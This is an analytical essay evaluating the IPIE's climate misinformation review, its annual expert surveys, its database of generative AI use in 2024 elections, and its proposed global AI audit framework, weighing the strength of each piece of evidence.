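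The search terms partly determined these findings, since they included "greenwashing", "denial" and "obstruction", which mostly turn up studies of people who mislead. The evidence that particular companies misled people is still strong, and some of it comes from comparing their statements with their investments. Two of the four outside reviewers, Robert Brulle and Jennifer Jacquet, had also written studies that the review cites, which makes the outside check less independent. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and climate scientists at the IPCC also assess their colleagues' work.

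Some claims about the review overstate its findings. In the Guardian article *Climate Misinformation Turning Crisis Into Catastrophe, Report Says*, Carrington (2025) reported the researchers as saying that bots and trolls "hugely amplify" false narratives. The review cites a study in which bots wrote nearly a quarter of the tweets about the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and tended to promote denial. But in another study it cites, 83 percent of the suspected bot accounts supported climate activism. The sceptical minority sought out conversations with human users, so they may have had disproportionate influence.

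The IPIE's synopsis attributes a decline in public trust and weaker policy coordination to misleading narratives. The full text is more cautious, because several of the studies found limited effects, and one found that political ideology or social background mattered more for people's beliefs than exposure to misleading news. Conspiracy theories have the clearest link to distrust of science.

The synopsis also lists four responses whose impact "has been consistently positive": laws on carbon reporting, lawsuits to enforce them, coalitions and education. Yet the full text calls research on litigation "relatively limited" and mostly describes what litigation could achieve. On education, one study found that a climate course changed the views of up to a third of conservative students, while another found smaller benefits among very religious and right-wing people. Results were also mixed for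 inoculation, or showing people a weakened example of a misleading argument so that they recognise it later. As with the remedies of 2023, the IPIE has better evidence that researchers recommend these responses than that they work.

The largest gap in the research is geographical. Of the 300 publications, 70 focus on the United States, only one focuses on Africa, and 32 compare countries. The IPIE calls the lack of research on the Global South "the elephant in the room". The IPIE's selection rules widened the gap by excluding work in languages other than English and favouring frequently cited papers.

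### The climate review and COP30

COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil, took place five months after the review came out, and information integrity was one of its themes. It would be easy to conclude that the IPIE helped to put it there. The dates tell against this:

- **September 2024:** Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. IISD, a sustainable development institute, traces the later climate initiative to a commitment in this agreement. The IPIE announced its own climate panel at the same summit.
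- **19 November 2024:** Brazil, the UN and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, launched the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro.
- **June 2025:** The IPIE published its review and a Summary for Policymakers, the IPIE's *Facts, Fakes, and Climate Science* (2025).
- **31 August 2025:** The UN's call for practical contributions closed. It had promised to present a selection at COP30.
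- **November 2025:** COP30 took place.

The initiative was seven months old when the review appeared. In the launch announcement, the UN's *G20 Leaders’ Summit* (2024), the three founders said they were joining forces against disinformation campaigns that delay climate action. The Brazilian government's *Fact or Fake?* (2024) likewise presents it as a joint project of Brazil, the UN and UNESCO. The IPIE's review describes the initiative as "spearheaded by Brazil and coordinated through UNESCO" and dates it to 2024.

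The IPIE headlined its press release about the summit "Information Integrity Takes Center Stage at COP30" and followed this with a warning that climate action depends on public trust. In the headline, the IPIE associates itself with the event without claiming to have caused it. The review could still have helped delegates argue for a policy that Brazil and the UN had already chosen. A COP30 decision or a government's negotiating position that cites the review would be better evidence of influence.

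## What its surveys, election database and audit panel found

The IPIE also gathers its own evidence. It surveys researchers every year, has built a database of AI use in elections, and asked sixteen experts to agree on how to audit AI systems. None of this work pools results from experiments, so it cannot show how much a threat or a remedy changes what people believe.

### Four surveys of experts

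In its first survey, the IPIE (2023) asked 289 scientists whether the information environment in the countries they studied would get worse in 2024. Fifty-four percent thought it would, and 12 percent expected it to improve. The pessimistic share has risen in each survey since.

| Survey | Respondents | Countries | Share expecting a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 54 | 54 percent |
| 2024 | 412 | 66 | 63 percent |
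| 2025 | 438 | 76 | 72 percent |
| 2026 | 470 | 71 | about 75 percent |

Respondents have blamed platforms more consistently than AI. The IPIE's *Expert Survey on the Global Information Environment 2024* (2024) found that they were most worried about social media platform owners, governments and politicians. A year later, three quarters called the lack of platform accountability a big or extreme threat. In the latest results announced by the IPIE (2026), unaccountable platforms were still the main concern, ahead of generative AI, but worry about AI had grown, especially about AI-generated video.

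In *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), the press release on that year's survey, the IPIE attributed the expected decline to "the rise of artificial intelligence". In the survey, 63 percent of respondents expected a decline for any reason, and 63 percent thought AI-generated material had already done harm. These results are easy to confuse, but neither shows that respondents expected a decline because of AI. A separate question came closer, with 67 percent worried about AI's growing impact over the next five years.

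The 2026 survey also covered the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Readers who get an answer there have less reason to visit the news sites it draws on, and the IPIE raised the question of how the summaries affect news traffic and the range of viewpoints people see. Search engines had been the technology experts liked best. In the IPIE's *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), a large majority considered their effects positive, especially compared with those of social media and AI.

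### How far the yearly figures are comparable

In 2023 the IPIE invited people who had written a peer-reviewed article about the information environment to take its survey, and offered the questionnaire in five languages. The IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) reports that by 2025 it was also recruiting through professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations, to get a better spread of countries and disciplines. This probably made the sample more representative, but it also made comparison with the first sample harder.

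The survey result can change because different experts respond, even if nobody changes their mind. In 2024, 75 percent of experts on "global majority" countries were pessimistic, compared with 63 percent overall. If these experts made up a third of the sample, for example, 57 percent of the others would have been pessimistic. If they made up half of the next sample and each group's views stayed the same, the overall figure would rise to 66 percent.

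In random samples of these sizes, chance could produce a rise of about three points, as in 2026, but would not usually produce one of nine points, as in 2024 and again in 2025. The IPIE's samples are not random, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 2025 response rate was 17 percent, so the IPIE approached about 2,600 people and more than 2,100 did not answer. They may have been less worried than those who did, or just busier. Pessimism among the researchers the IPIE reaches has probably grown since 2023, but the record level in 2026 may not reflect a real increase over 2025.

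Even with a perfect sample, the survey would measure experts' expectations, not the information environment itself. The percentage is the share of experts who expect a decline, whatever its size. A country scores 100 percent if all ten of its experts expect a slight decline, but only 50 percent if five of ten expect a collapse. The IPIE also has not shown whether earlier forecasts came true. That would require a measure of how each country's information environment changed in 2024, and the Scientific Panel on indexing is still developing such measures.

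Sacha Altay, lead author of the IPIE's 2024 survey report, has since surveyed 106 French practitioners who deal with disinformation in the armed forces, government, regulators, civil society and the media (*Disinformation in practice*, 2026). Like the academics, they blamed platforms and the structures that amplify content for the spread of disinformation more than public demand for it. Academics are therefore not alone in this diagnosis, although practitioners and researchers read much of the same work and could share the same mistakes.

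The surveys are more reliable on researchers' own working conditions, which respondents experience directly. In 2025, 34 percent said they censored themselves on social media out of concern for their careers, and the rate was higher among those who focus on developing countries. Nearly a quarter feared losing funding. Respondents also reported harassment and doxxing (the publication of someone's private details). Lack of money overtook lack of data as the main barrier to research that year, and the IPIE named both as barriers again in 2026. The low response rate still makes these figures less certain, since people who have been harassed may be more likely than others to respond, or less likely.

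### The election database

In May 2025 the IPIE published a database of generative AI in the national elections of 2024. Researchers searched media reports from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections and recorded 215 incidents, such as a fake audio message from a candidate or an AI image in a party's advertising. A scientific panel vetted the results. The IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) gives these main findings:

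- 80 percent of the countries had incidents.
- 90 percent of the incidents involved creating content, including audio, images, videos and social media posts.
- 46 percent had no known source. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent, foreign actors 20 percent and others 9 percent.
- 69 percent had a harmful role in the election, as the reports described them.

The first figure means that 40 of the 50 countries had at least one reported incident. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, reports that the United States and India had 30 each, together more than a quarter of the database. Countries such as Finland and Palau had very few, in some cases only one, but each of the 40 countries adds the same two percentage points to the total. The figure does not measure how many voters came across the material or how many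 votes it changed. The IPIE (2025) acknowledged in its press release that it "remains difficult to measure the specific impact" of generative AI on a particular election.

Because the incidents come from news reports, the database probably overstates the share of AI uses that were harmful. Journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake of a candidate than a campaign worker who uses a chatbot to tidy up a leaflet. AI use may also have gone unreported in some of the ten countries without incidents. Most of these countries have small populations, and CIVICUS lists thin press coverage and low internet use among the possible reasons that no incidents were found.

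The 69 percent also depends on how the media portrayed each case. Inga Trauthig, who led the analysis, went further and said that harmful misuse had "largely eclipsed" the technology's potential benefits in 2024. News reports cannot establish that, because they tend to miss routine benefits. Even so, 38 percent of the incidents involving national parties and candidates, about 20 cases, were beneficial, and some of these helped parties reach voters or make information more accessible. CIVICUS wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, though it reports the constructive ones a few paragraphs later.

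### Whether the alarm was overstated

Two months after the database appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a paper arguing that people had greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, gathered estimates of how much of the material in circulation was AI-generated:

| Place | Material examined | AI-generated share |
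|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1 percent |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9 percent |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6 percent |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1 percent |

These results are compatible with the IPIE's, because AI can be used in many elections and still make up little of the content in each. The IPIE stresses that AI use is now global, while Simon and Altay stress that there was little of it. Altay also co-edited the IPIE's 2025 survey report. Simon and Altay's percentages are a better guide to how much AI material voters encountered, because each is a share of a known total. But they probably miss a good deal of AI-written text, which is harder to recognise than a fake video.

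Simon and Altay's second argument is that voters come to a campaign with party loyalties and social ties that advertising seldom shifts. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. If ordinary campaign material changes so few votes, making more of it cheaply should not change many either. This argument is convincing for posts and videos, but less so for chatbots, which can reply to voters. Digital Watch's *Campaigning in the age of generative AI* describes research in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots moved a noticeable share of undecided voters towards a candidate.

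In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) of New York University consider both alarm and reassurance premature. They tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in political communication and found only 71 examples. Political consultants submitted very few, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Meta and Google label some political ads as digitally created, but the labels were missing from the downloadable data, so assistants had to look through the ads one by one. A team at Purdue University that also collected posts by ordinary users found just under 500 examples going back to 2017. The size of such a database thus depends heavily on what its makers look for and where.

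Simon and Altay agree that better data is needed, but argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left clear traces, such as gaps between polls and results. That is a good reason to doubt that deepfakes decided many elections in 2024. It does not rule out smaller effects, as they acknowledge, and these can matter in a close race.

A single label for harm also hides differences between uses. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), a study in New Media & Society, combined cases from two tracking projects and sorted them into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. It considered separately whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct. A candidate who uses a clone of her own voice to read her real programme in another language would do well on both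 counts. If a stranger used the same clone to announce the right polling hours, the information would be correct but the speaker would be an impostor. This classification is more informative than the IPIE's harmful share, although it too covers only cases that came to public attention.

All these findings describe the campaigns of 2024. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which supports election authorities, warned in *Brave New Ballot* that the early evidence was no reason to be less vigilant, partly because of the volume of synthetic content. By the US midterms of November 2026, AI-made ads had become common. The World Economic Forum's *Why synthetic media is a new kind of cybersecurity threat* (2026) cites a Reuters report that AI content was now a standard campaign tool. Its author heads a company that sells deepfake detection, but spending figures support this claim.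 Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, reported that the $187 million was over 3,000 times as much as in 2024.

That would put the 2024 total at only about $60,000. The IPIE's database therefore covers a period before American campaigns spent much on promoting AI ads, and its finding that candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents is unlikely to hold for the midterms. Campaigns paid because they wanted people to see the ads, but the spending is not evidence that the ads worked.

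### What the audit panel agreed

An AI audit tests whether a system does what it should and whether it causes harm. In the tap-water example, an auditor of the app that ranks posts could measure how many users see the false notice and how many see the newspaper's correction, then check whether the gap is wider for people who read in a minority language. The company's staff could do this, as could a university, or the residents if they had the data.

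The Scientific Panel on Global Standards for AI Audits began by reviewing the literature on existing practice. The IPIE (2024) found that internal auditors usually get more access than outsiders, but that the audited organisation may keep the results to itself. It recommended also involving external auditors, such as academics and civil society groups, and the communities an AI system affects. Most audits took place in North America and Europe and covered effects there, although the systems are used worldwide.

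After nine months of deliberation, the IPIE announced a framework in December 2024. The IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four main requirements:

- Auditors must be independent and have the expertise to judge social, environmental and technical risks.
- They must have full access to the models, data and documentation.
- They must consider effects around the world, especially in the Global South.
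- They must make their findings and recommendations public, so that affected communities can take part in what follows.

The panel wanted audits to cover the whole supply chain, from rare-earth mining to model development, rather than only check compliance with rules or confirm a developer's claims. These audits would reveal harms that a test of the finished product misses, such as dangerous conditions at a mine. They would also be much larger and more expensive, and few auditors know both mining and machine learning.

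Access is the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers surveyed by the IPIE say that platforms withhold data, and under a voluntary framework an auditor could get it only if the developer agreed or a law required it.

### Efforts to get the framework adopted

The IPIE was lobbying for AI audits before it had a framework for them. When a UN advisory body asked for comments on its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the IPIE objected in *AI Audits Key to Governance* (March 2024) that the report did not mention audits. It asked the UN to put audits at the centre of AI governance and to support legal protection for academics and journalists who carry them out. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, served on both the UN body and the IPIE's audit panel.

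In February 2025 the IPIE took the framework to the AI Action Summit in Paris. Howard attended, and in the IPIE's *World Leaders Must Deliver on Global Transparency Standards at Paris AI Summit* (2025) he compared AI with the oil and tobacco industries, which governments regulate to prevent catastrophic harm. The IPIE called on leaders to make global audit standards central to AI governance.

No law or technical standard is known to have adopted the framework. Evidence of its influence would be a law or standard that cites it or adopts a distinctive part of it, such as its requirement that auditors examine the whole supply chain. A new law that only required independent audits would be weaker evidence, because others were already calling for them when the IPIE began.

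### Whether sixteen experts make a consensus

The IPIE presents the framework as the product of "independent scientific consensus" and its criteria as recognised by "the global scientific community". According to the IPIE's full report, *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), the panel's 16 members worked in computing, social science or the humanities. Their specialities included algorithmic auditing, data journalism and indigenous data sovereignty (the right of indigenous peoples to control data about themselves).

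A scientific consensus usually means that most researchers in a field accept a conclusion, generally because independent studies support it. Agreement on one text among 16 specialists from different backgrounds is useful in a new field, but it does not show that other specialists would sign it. The IPIE itself had written in March 2024 that there was "no consensus on what should be audited, by whom". A panel can propose an answer in nine months, but it can hardly change the opinion of a whole field in that time.

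Some of the framework also concerns values, which evidence alone cannot settle. The panel's observation that current audits rarely involve independent auditors is factual and could be tested by counting audits. Its rule that auditors must publish their findings reflects a judgment that the public's interest outweighs a developer's trade secrets and the risk of exposing security flaws. Experts can give good reasons for preferring publication, but a government could weigh these interests differently without making a scientific error.

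The IPIE could test its claim fairly easily, since it already surveys hundreds of researchers every year. It could ask them and professional auditors whether they accept each of the four requirements. Until it does, "expert recommendation" is a more accurate description.

### The other AI panels

The IPIE lists three more Scientific Panels whose subjects involve AI or social media, but none appears to have published an assessment as of early December 2026. The panels on peacebuilding and child protection are more than two years old, so both have taken much longer than usual.

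The panel on AI and Economic Inclusion started at the Paris summit under Jen Schradie, a digital sociologist at Sciences Po. Its task is to summarise research on how AI systems affect people's access to jobs, banking, housing and government services, and to find the best ways to prevent discrimination by gender, race and class.
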